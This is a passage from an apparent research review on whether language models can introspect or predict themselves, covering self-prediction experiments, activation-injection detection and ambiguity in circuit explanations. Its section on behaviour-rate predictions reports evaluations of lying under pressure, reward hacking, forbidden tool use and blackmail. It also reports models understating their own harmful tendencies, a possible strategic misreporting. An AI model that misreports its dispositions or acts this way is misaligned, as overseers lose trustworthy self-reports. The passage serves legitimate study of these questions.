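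A model's stated preferences matched the actual preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own no better than expected from similarity alone. Their correlation with a near-twin's preferences was not significantly lower than with the model's own, and their correlation with an unrelated model's was only 0.03 lower. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences that had no correct continuation.

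Requiring a model to predict itself better than similarity alone would explain may be too strict. If a model reported its own preferences perfectly, its reports would match another model's preferences exactly as well as the two models' preferences matched each other. The correlation would rise in a straight line with similarity, and the model's correlation with its own preferences would fall on that line, so it would show no extra advantage. But that correlation would be 1, and in the grammar experiment the correlation between a model's reports and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25. This low figure is clearer evidence than the lack of an extra advantage that these models did not report their own preferences well.

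The two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and the models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at it before training. Neither study trained a model nearly identical to Llama on Llama's behaviour. If such a model predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, the 17-point advantage would be due to similarity. The advantage could still involve simulation, since the similar model could predict Llama by simulating itself.

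A related experiment shows how a model can seem to report an internal state when it is only judging its own text. Comşa and Shanahan counted it as introspection when a model correctly inferred its temperature from a sentence it had just written. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the system picks each token. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that a patient who reads a thermometer knows whether she has a fever, but so does anyone else who reads it. They reserve "introspection" for a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

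Four models were asked to write a factual, plain or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then say whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same sentences.

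Temperature is hard for a model to detect, though, because no activation encodes it directly. The system applies it after the network has scored the possible tokens. A model could notice a high temperature only indirectly, for example by tracking how often it wrote words it had scored as unlikely. Failure to detect temperature is therefore weak evidence about the states that a network does compute.

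### Predicting rates of behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested predictions about general tendencies. Their nine evaluations measure demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to pushback, exploiting a faulty marking scheme, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's rules, passing the airline's customers to a human agent, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested nine models and ran three of them, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of twelve model entries.

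Each evaluation measures the rate of a behaviour under several conditions. For pushback, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. Blandfort and Pawar score a set of predictions by its correlation with the measured rates. A model that gives in more often on law than on physics scores well if it predicts a higher rate for law, even if it gets both rates wrong. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0 percent for every subject, which counts as a score of zero.

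Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain chance errors. The pushback rates, for example, come from only 20 questions per subject. The highest achievable correlation is called the noise ceiling. If repeating the measurement would give rates that correlate at R with the first set, then a share R of the variation in the measured rates is real, and the true rates correlate with the measured ones at √R, which is the ceiling. With R = 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a score of 0.24 is 30 percent of it. Blandfort and Pawar left out cases with R below 0.5, since a low score there would be weak evidence about the predictor.

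These are the average correlations:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| **From a description of the situation** | |
| The model, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| **From the model's record in other conditions** | |
| The model, asked about itself | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked about the model | +0.28 |
| **From the exact test items** | |
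| The model, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself (average) | +0.35 |
| **From other models' measured behaviour** | |
| Average rate of the other models | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The question about AI agents in general scored +0.28 and the question about the model itself scored +0.24, a difference within the margin of error. The +0.35 for other models' answers may be partly due to averaging, which cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

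The +0.53 comes from measured behaviour and reflects how much the models have in common, so it is not a score that self-prediction has to beat. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's variation that is specific to it as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with other models' average behaviour and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is 44 percent. For factual knowledge, it was only about 4 percent because models tend to find the same subjects hard, which leaves a model little room to show self-knowledge there.

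The two airline evaluations are among those with the most model-specific variation. Models shown the items predicted better when asked about themselves (correlations of +0.11 and +0.22) than when asked about AI agents in general (−0.09 and +0.02). Other models' answers did about as well or better (+0.24 and +0.21), so this difference may not reflect self-knowledge. Each correlation is also based on only seven tasks, and the models had to predict a long interaction from its opening.

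Self-predictions made from the exact items still correlated with the model's behaviour (+0.12) after controlling for other models' average behaviour. They therefore contain a little information that the average lacks, but it may come from reading the items well rather than from knowledge of the model.

### A flattering shift

Asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, did shift its predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the predicted rates were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when the model was shown the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, the predicted rate was higher. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more tentative than their planned analyses.

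Self-flattery alone would not explain the low correlations. If a model predicts rates of 0, 10 and 20 percent when the true rates are 15, 25 and 35 percent, it understates each by 15 points, but its predictions still correlate perfectly with the true rates. The models' predictions were too low and also poorly matched the differences between conditions.

The models might know their tendencies and conceal them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique in which the model states only how many behaviours on a list it would show, so it never has to admit to a particular one. Across six smaller models and four evaluations, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. This makes it unlikely that simple reluctance to admit to particular behaviours explains the poor predictions, but Blandfort and Pawar say they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic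 misreporting.

The largest models' self-reports were not clearly better than those of smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they scored only 0.02 higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done. The models learned to make narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before it. Learning to predict responses to single prompts did not help them predict rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes a single answer while it processes a prompt, but that no single run contains such a rate.

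Asking a model about its state can change what researchers want to measure. Martorell and Bianchi trained probes for four states, including happiness and interest, in eight open models and asked the models to rate each state from 0 to 9. Where ratings and probe readings were positively related, readings taken before the question explained an average of 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings, and readings taken after it explained 13.6 percent. A rating was usually no more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other states.

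### Explanations and edited prompts

A model that predicts its own rates badly might still give useful explanations of individual answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A separate predictor model then had to say how the first model would answer for a similar patient, who differed in at most two features. It did this once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

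gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation's gain is the share of errors it removes, so raising accuracy from 80 to 84 percent is a gain of 20 percent. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

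| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, but explanations from other families produced 88 to 95 percent as much gain. Part of the difference may come from written reasoning, which a model can consult when it explains its answer but an outsider can't see. The Gemma models, which don't write such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 percentage points, but it was still statistically significant. In some runs the explanation came before the answer and could have shaped it. The comparison also excluded other models from the same family, so it doesn't show whether a very similar model's explanations would work as well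 as the model's own.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

In an August 2026 study, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of changes to a prompt. An automated investigator searched for surprising behaviour and tested possible causes. In one case, it found that Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in one of 30. The trained models' task is to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour.

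Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on nearly 24,000 claims about its own behaviour and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen. They then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. In both directions, the outsider did as well as the model itself. Neither clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without this training. In another run, they added a penalty that kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged during training, but its predictions did not improve. Changes in behaviour during training are therefore unlikely to be the only reason the model had no advantage in predicting itself.

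Belinda Li and colleagues had found privileged access with the same two models on the narrower task of predicting whether removing a hint would change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear on a broader task, because both models first have to learn how the target usually behaves.

### What failure would show

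The studies set different tasks and compare the model with different outsiders:

| Study | What has to be predicted | Outsider | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short answer | A different model trained on the same examples | 13 to 17 points |
| Song and colleagues | The model's own preferences between sentences or words | Other models, including near-twins | None |
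| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates across many situations | Other models, and the same question about AI in general | Almost none |
| Mayne and colleagues | Another answer, with the help of an explanation | Explanations from other model families | 2 to 4 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of editing a prompt | A different model trained on the same claims | None |

A trained model's advantage over outsiders is largest when it could compute the answer by simulating a few words. The advantage disappears when the model would have to simulate many situations or a long response to an altered prompt. Self-simulation would produce this pattern, but the controls also differed between tasks. The two studies that found an advantage used outsiders from other model families, and the study that compared very similar models involved no training.

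A model can have a self-model and still fail the test, because the test detects only information that the outsider lacks. The self-describing version of tit for tat has a self-model, but an observer who has watched enough varied games can predict its moves as well as it can.

Blandfort and Pawar's results are stronger evidence against a self-model than a comparison with a well-informed rival, because a representation of a model's own dispositions has to vary with those dispositions. If a model's answers about itself fit other models almost as well, they mostly describe AI assistants in general, much as Claude's account of addition described how people add. This conclusion is limited to the tendencies Blandfort and Pawar measured. Models fine-tuned to seek risk did change their self-descriptions to match, so some dispositions can affect what a model says about itself.

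None of these comparisons shows how a model arrives at a correct self-prediction. Researchers could find out by intervening in an open model such as Llama. If the model simulates its answer, its activations should encode "Fuji" before it gives the second letter, and replacing that encoding with the one for "Everest" should change the letter from "u" to "v". If the model instead uses a stored description of how it tends to answer, changing that description should alter its predictions across many prompts.

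## Language models that detect changes to their own activations

A language model that says it is thinking about bread may be describing its activations or imitating people who say such things. Usually nobody can tell which, because nobody knows what the activations would have to contain for the statement to be true. Lindsey avoided this problem by adding a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. He knew when he had injected a concept and which one, so he could mark every answer right or wrong, and a model that was making things up would be right only by luck.

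To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and would do so in only some trials. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model answered.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. Most injections went undetected, and some of the answers in those trials were odd. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

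The experiment directly addresses three of Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness. A successful answer is accurate, and it depends on the injected state. It also can't come from the model rereading its own text, because Lindsey counted only answers that claimed an injection before naming the concept. The evidence for the fourth criterion, that the model represents the state as its own, is indirect. The model says "yes" before it names the concept, and a mere tendency to say "bread" would not explain the "yes".

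### Why "yes" is harder to explain than "bread"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concentrates on detection. Adding a vector for "bread" in a late layer unsurprisingly makes a model write "bread", but the vector has no obvious connection with the word "yes". To correctly answer "yes" when asked whether its activations have been changed, the network has to detect that they don't fit the context and use that to produce its reply.

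A more mundane explanation is that injections make models say "yes" to everything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises work by Godet, who found something like this in the model Mistral 22B. Steering raised the score for "yes" by similar amounts on the injection question and on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Lindsey checked for this effect in Claude by asking unrelated questions whose answer is normally no, and the injections did not make Claude say "yes" more often.

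The 2026 paper tests a more specific version in Gemma 3 27B, in which the detectable vectors are those that point partly along a single direction towards "yes". If that were the whole mechanism, the model could never detect both a vector and its exact opposite. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts, where the model had detected each concept in at least 32 percent of trials. They subtracted one concept's vector from the other's and injected the result in both directions. In 23.3 percent of pairs, the model claimed an injection both times. A single direction may still contribute, but it can't fully explain how the model detects injections.

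### Switching off a default "No"

The researchers injected vectors at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers and traced their influence through two groups of features. Gate features, in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gate features. Some evidence carriers are specific to a subject, such as features for geological terms when the injected concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal transitions.

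A hypothetical circuit with one gate and two evidence carriers shows why the second group is needed. Let x be the amount injected along some direction. One carrier has the activation max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x), and the gate's activation is

g = max(0, 10 − 3·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, −x)).

Suppose the model answers "No" whenever g is above 4. Without an injection, g is 10, so the model answers "No". With x = 3 or x = −3, g falls to 1 and the model answers "Yes". A small injection of x = 1 leaves g at 7, so the model misses it. Each carrier responds to only one direction, but together they let the gate respond to both. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, which cover many directions.

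Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1 percent of trials. Resetting the features that most directly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so the model seems to answer "Yes" mainly because the injection suppresses its default "No".

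The evidence for the carriers is less direct. For six example concepts, resetting all the carriers for the leading gate roughly doubled that gate's activation, as the account predicts. Resetting only the top-ranked carriers reduced detection modestly, perhaps because many others carry similar information.

### What post-training adds

A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then post-train it to act as an assistant. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares Gemma before and after this step, and also after the removal of a direction that makes it refuse requests:

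| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injection strength | Claims an injection when there is none | Claims an injection when there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | up to 4 | 42.3% | 39.5–41.7% |
| Post-trained | 2 | 0% | 10.8% |
| Post-trained | 4 | 0% | about 39% |
| Post-trained, without refusal direction | 2 | 7.3% | 63.8% |

The base model answers "yes" about 40 percent of the time whether or not the researchers have changed its activations, so its correct answers are not evidence that it detects the changes. The post-trained model answers "yes" only when the researchers have changed its activations, though no more often than the base model does, even at the higher strength.

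The last row suggests that the post-trained model's answers understate what its activations contain. Post-training often teaches models to deny having thoughts, which may suppress correct claims along with false ones.

The published training stages of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, help narrow down the cause. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, it claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, it did so 9.8 points more often. The researchers then ran their own short training on 5,000 such pairs and got a difference of +14.4 points, while training on the better answers alone gave −13.5 points. The contrast between answers seems to matter, even though none of this training involved injections.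 The subject of the pairs seems to matter little, since pairs from any single subject area produced some ability to tell when an injection was present.

### Guessing "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something has happened without detecting what. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen claimed an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 percent, but neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. There were no false claims in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. (Samples this small are compatible with true rates of up to about 10 and 6 percent.)

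The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partial access to the injected content, an injection of "trumpets" should at least sometimes have led to a guess of another instrument.

Three further experiments separate detecting from naming:

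- When the model had already written the concept's name earlier in the conversation, naming improved more than detection did. At one layer in Qwen, correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, while detection never rose by more than 11.4 points at any layer.
- When the injection stopped before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but for injections in layer 50 and later the answer mentioned the concept much less often.
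- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average for injections in layer 35.

These results fit the idea that the model first detects a disturbance and then outputs a default guess, unless continued steering pushes it towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to an account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up the details.

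"Content-agnostic" is a good description of what reaches the answer, but some of the earlier processing depends on content. In Gemma, some evidence carriers are specific to a subject, and detection depends heavily on the concept. At the strength used for the circuit analysis, the model detected "trees" 97 percent of the time and "monuments" never. The content affects whether the gates close, but information about it seems to get lost before the report.

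Lederman and Mahowald also asked the injected models about somebody else, which a test of the risk vector should do too. At many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed to have received one itself. That looks like a tendency to say "yes" to questions of this form. They therefore focused on layers and strengths where the model made the claim mainly about itself. Even at one of these settings, Qwen claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3 percent of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have received an injection itself more often than it made either of these claims. Some of the effect therefore remains after these controls, but a "yes" from an injected model is weaker evidence than the lack of false claims in ordinary trials suggests.

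### An obsession with no injection

Singh and colleagues tried to produce the same disturbance through the prompt, without editing the activations. They told each model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, frequently answered "injection" on these trials when the only other option was "no injection". When the researchers added manipulation of the text as a third option, Llama was close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen strongly favoured the answer that nothing had happened.

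Singh and colleagues conclude that success may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. A program that reported "my activations were altered" whenever its activations got unusually large would also pass the original test, without representing its own state as such. Mistaking the source of a disturbance is not decisive, because, as they accept, a genuine monitor could be ignorant of causes. Someone may notice that she can't stop thinking about bread and have no idea why, but she would at least know that she was thinking about bread. Together with the finding about apples, their result means that the models' monitor often registers neither what the disturbance is nor where it came from.

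Such a monitor would be a poor source of information about a strategy because it responds to departures from what is normal in a context, and a system's settled habits are part of what is normal for it. If Dennett's chess program had an alarm for unusual internal activity, its habit of bringing the queen out early would not set it off. The same limit counts against Lindsey's suggestion that models know their trained habits partly through a similar mechanism. An alarm might register that fine-tuning had changed something, but it wouldn't indicate what had changed, so it can't explain why the models in those experiments said that they preferred risk.

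### Reports on the network's machinery

Injected thoughts do not occur in a model's normal use. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) instead trains models to report facts about their ordinary processing. Proprioception is the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking. Geiping argues that, unlike introspection, it concerns facts that an outsider can check.

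Geiping's main example uses networks whose layers each contain many small components, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for every token. A typical question is which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". With up to 256 experts per layer, a blind guess is almost always wrong, and the conversation doesn't contain the answer. He requires that the state exist whether or not the model reports it, that the text not reveal it, and that natural changes in the state change the report even if the text stays the same.

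Training changes the network, so an answer recorded earlier may no longer be correct. A model trained on outdated answers could only learn to guess them from the words. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same run of the network that he was using to train it. He also gave less weight to cases that a simple table of each word's usual experts would get right.

The models learned most of the tasks, including naming experts and reporting the entropy of their next-token predictions. They did not learn to report what share of the total weight the leading expert received. When training had changed the correct answer, they mostly gave the new one.

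But a model could also give the new answer by working out from the text which expert its present weights would choose, without reading its actual choice. Geiping's definition allows this, since it doesn't require any particular pathway. Near-ties are a useful test because tiny rounding differences decide between two experts even though the text is identical. The models usually named one of the two but could only guess which had been selected. When Geiping changed the selected expert artificially, the models did better than chance for most kinds of change, which is some evidence that their reports depend on what the network actually did. These results show what models can learn to report after special training, but being able to name its experts gives a model no information about how it tends to behave.

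### A readable state that does nothing

One of the quantities in Geiping's questions is the entropy of the next-token predictions, which is lower when a model is more certain about what comes next. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that post-trained models are more certain when they continue their own text. Five models read answers by all five to the same 20 questions, and each model's predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. A base model did not show this pattern. Post-trained models therefore recognise their own writing, at least in the sense that it changes their predictions.

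The researchers then looked inside Llama 3.1 70B for the cause. They grouped activations by the entropy of the model's next prediction and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve, so the researchers could read the model's uncertainty from its activations. This might suggest that the model uses this representation to regulate how certain it is.

To test whether the representation controlled entropy, the researchers steered the activations towards each group's average. If it did, steering towards a group whose entropy was one unit higher should raise the output's entropy by about one unit, a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.011 in conversations and 0.035 on web text. The state carries the information but doesn't meet Yetman's role condition for this behaviour, though it could have another use.

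A different representation, which tracks surprise, did have an effect. Surprise is S = −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Steering towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the output by roughly the expected amount. This representation may partly explain the recognition effect, because a model's own text contains few tokens with high surprise.

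### Did you mean to say that?

A model can also report that words in its answer were not its own. Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the reply an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" into the activations for the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect, so the model apparently used activations from before the reply to answer the question.

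G. and Lindsey studied this ability in Llama with requests such as "Think of a food". They instructed the model to answer and then judge whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When they had started the answer for it, with words such as "Haggis is", it reported this with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. They then replaced the stored activations for the request with those from "Describe haggis", and the probability fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model judged who had written the beginning. Its effect did not pass through the surprise representation, so the model recognises its own text in different ways when it predicts and when it reports.

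The researchers interpret the stored activations as the model's intention, which it compares with what it wrote. If they are right, the model would be using a representation of its plan for a new purpose, describing itself. But the replaced activations also record the request. If that request was to describe haggis, an answer about haggis fits it, so Llama may simply have been comparing the answer with the question. This objection applies less to Lindsey's experiment because he injected only a concept, and at suitable strengths Claude could still copy the original sentence correctly.

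Even if Llama does consult an intention, that intention covers only one answer. Across 50 attempts at each request of this kind, the post-trained model returned to the same few topics far more often than the base model did, so an observer could soon predict which food it would name as its favourite. But to recognise that "haggis" was not its own choice, Llama needs information only about the answer it was going to give this time, not about its tendency to give nearly the same answer every time.

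## Small networks with several equally good internal explanations

Three programs with different internals can play tit for tat identically, so an observer can't tell them apart by their moves. Looking inside should help, but several explanations of a system's internals may also fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

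Their main example computes XOR, a logic function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. (In the prisoner's dilemma, XOR would detect that the players had made different moves.) The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation of it has to say which steps lead to the output and which neurons carry them out. Researchers look for such explanations in two ways:

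- They find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that gives the right outputs when it runs alone, and then work out what each of its neurons computes.
- They start with an algorithm and search for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps.

Using the first method, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. For the second method, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to match them to the network's neurons, including at least one for each algorithm.

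The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median was 38 by the first method and 8 by the second. With five neurons, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match by the second.

Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four functions. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

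So many circuits qualify partly because the standard is weak. A circuit passes if it gives the right outputs on its own. This is a behavioural test of one piece of the network, and it doesn't show that the whole network relies on that piece.

### Two readings of the same neurons

In a hypothetical network with two hidden neurons, the same activations, h₁ and h₂, can support two interpretations. The network outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ is greater than 1.

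| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On one reading, h₁ above 2 means "the inputs are not both 1", and h₂ above 2 means "neither input is 1". The other reading swaps the roles, so h₁ above 3.5 means "neither" and h₂ above 0.5 means "not both". On both readings, the network outputs 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, and both fit every row of the table.

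A second XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained also has more than one equally good explanation. In one of its circuits, a neuron computes "not both" if the boundary between false and true is set at −0.003, and "neither" if it is set at 0.321. A second neuron in the same layer can be interpreted as computing whichever of these two functions the first does not.

### Matched interventions

We can decide between the two readings of the hypothetical network by intervening on it. If we run it on the inputs 0, 0 but replace h₁ with 3, its value for 0, 1, the output should not change under the first reading, because "not both" is true for both pairs of inputs. Under the second reading, the output should be 1, because "neither" has become false. The network computes 3 − 4 = −1 and outputs 0, so the second reading is wrong. The first reading is consistent with the results of every test of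 this kind.

Under causal abstraction, an algorithm explains a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. To test this, researchers patch activations from one run of the network into another and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Even perfect accuracy on this test does not always leave a single explanation. For the second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four of them matched the network perfectly. Two of the four are:

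- NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B), or "not both, and at least one";
- NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), or "not (both or neither)".

These two formulas always give the same output, and their steps match the same neurons with "true" and "false" swapped, so counting them as rival algorithms exaggerates the ambiguity. The ambiguity about where a step is located is more substantial, since either of two neurons can serve as the "at least one" step. The other two formulas use both neurons and include a redundant check.

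### A map that does the work itself

In larger networks, a single step of an algorithm may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. They change those numbers, then run the map backwards to get activations the network can continue from. The map is usually linear, and in practice it does little more than rotate the axes.

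Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
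3. Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces distinct activations, the map can determine the input from them and compute the algorithm's variables itself, even if the network never does. When someone changes a variable, the map can supply activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then works like Block's conversation machine, with the answers stored in the map rather than in the network.

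Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps to see whether this happens in practice. In one task, a model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango, and should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Their algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights almost perfectly. It also matched two small trained models that could not do the task, though less closely. These cases violate the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs where the theorem does not apply.

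On a simpler task with two possible answers, the most flexible map reached over 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network. For a trained network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the third layer no longer held the algorithm's variables. Flexible maps did almost perfectly in every layer, so their results gave no such evidence about where the variables were. One algorithm, which began by copying the first part of the input, stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it.

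### A pathway the network does not normally use

A linear intervention can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The third activation carries the signal. The first is disconnected because its value never affects the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

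Suppose the input is 1, and researchers patch in values from a run with input 5. Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), so the output is 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant activations, also gives an output of 5. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5. This works because the disconnected activation differs between the runs, and the patch carries part of that difference into the dormant activation, which affects the output.

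Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. They trained directions to reverse the model's preference for the correct name. One was in a block of layer 8 that, according to earlier research, contributes little to this task. The other was in the residual stream, the main channel between layers. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect through the relevant later weights. For the direction in the block, those weights are the block's output weights.

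| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing one direction within the block nearly halved it. Most of that effect disappeared when the ignored part of the direction was removed, as expected if the direction worked through a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same change.

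Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these are facts about how networks spread information, not illusions. They apply the test to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the copying network. After they remove the ignored part, patching 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject h₃. They also regard changing 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a partial effect can matter.

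The copying network is itself ambiguous. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the supposedly misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They think this defence of the direction is less plausible for GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

The dispute matters for trained steering vectors, such as the one Wang and colleagues used to make Gemma both choose risk and report it. Comparing such a vector with activations that occur without steering would help show whether the vector works through a dormant pathway.

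### Simple maps and simple explanations

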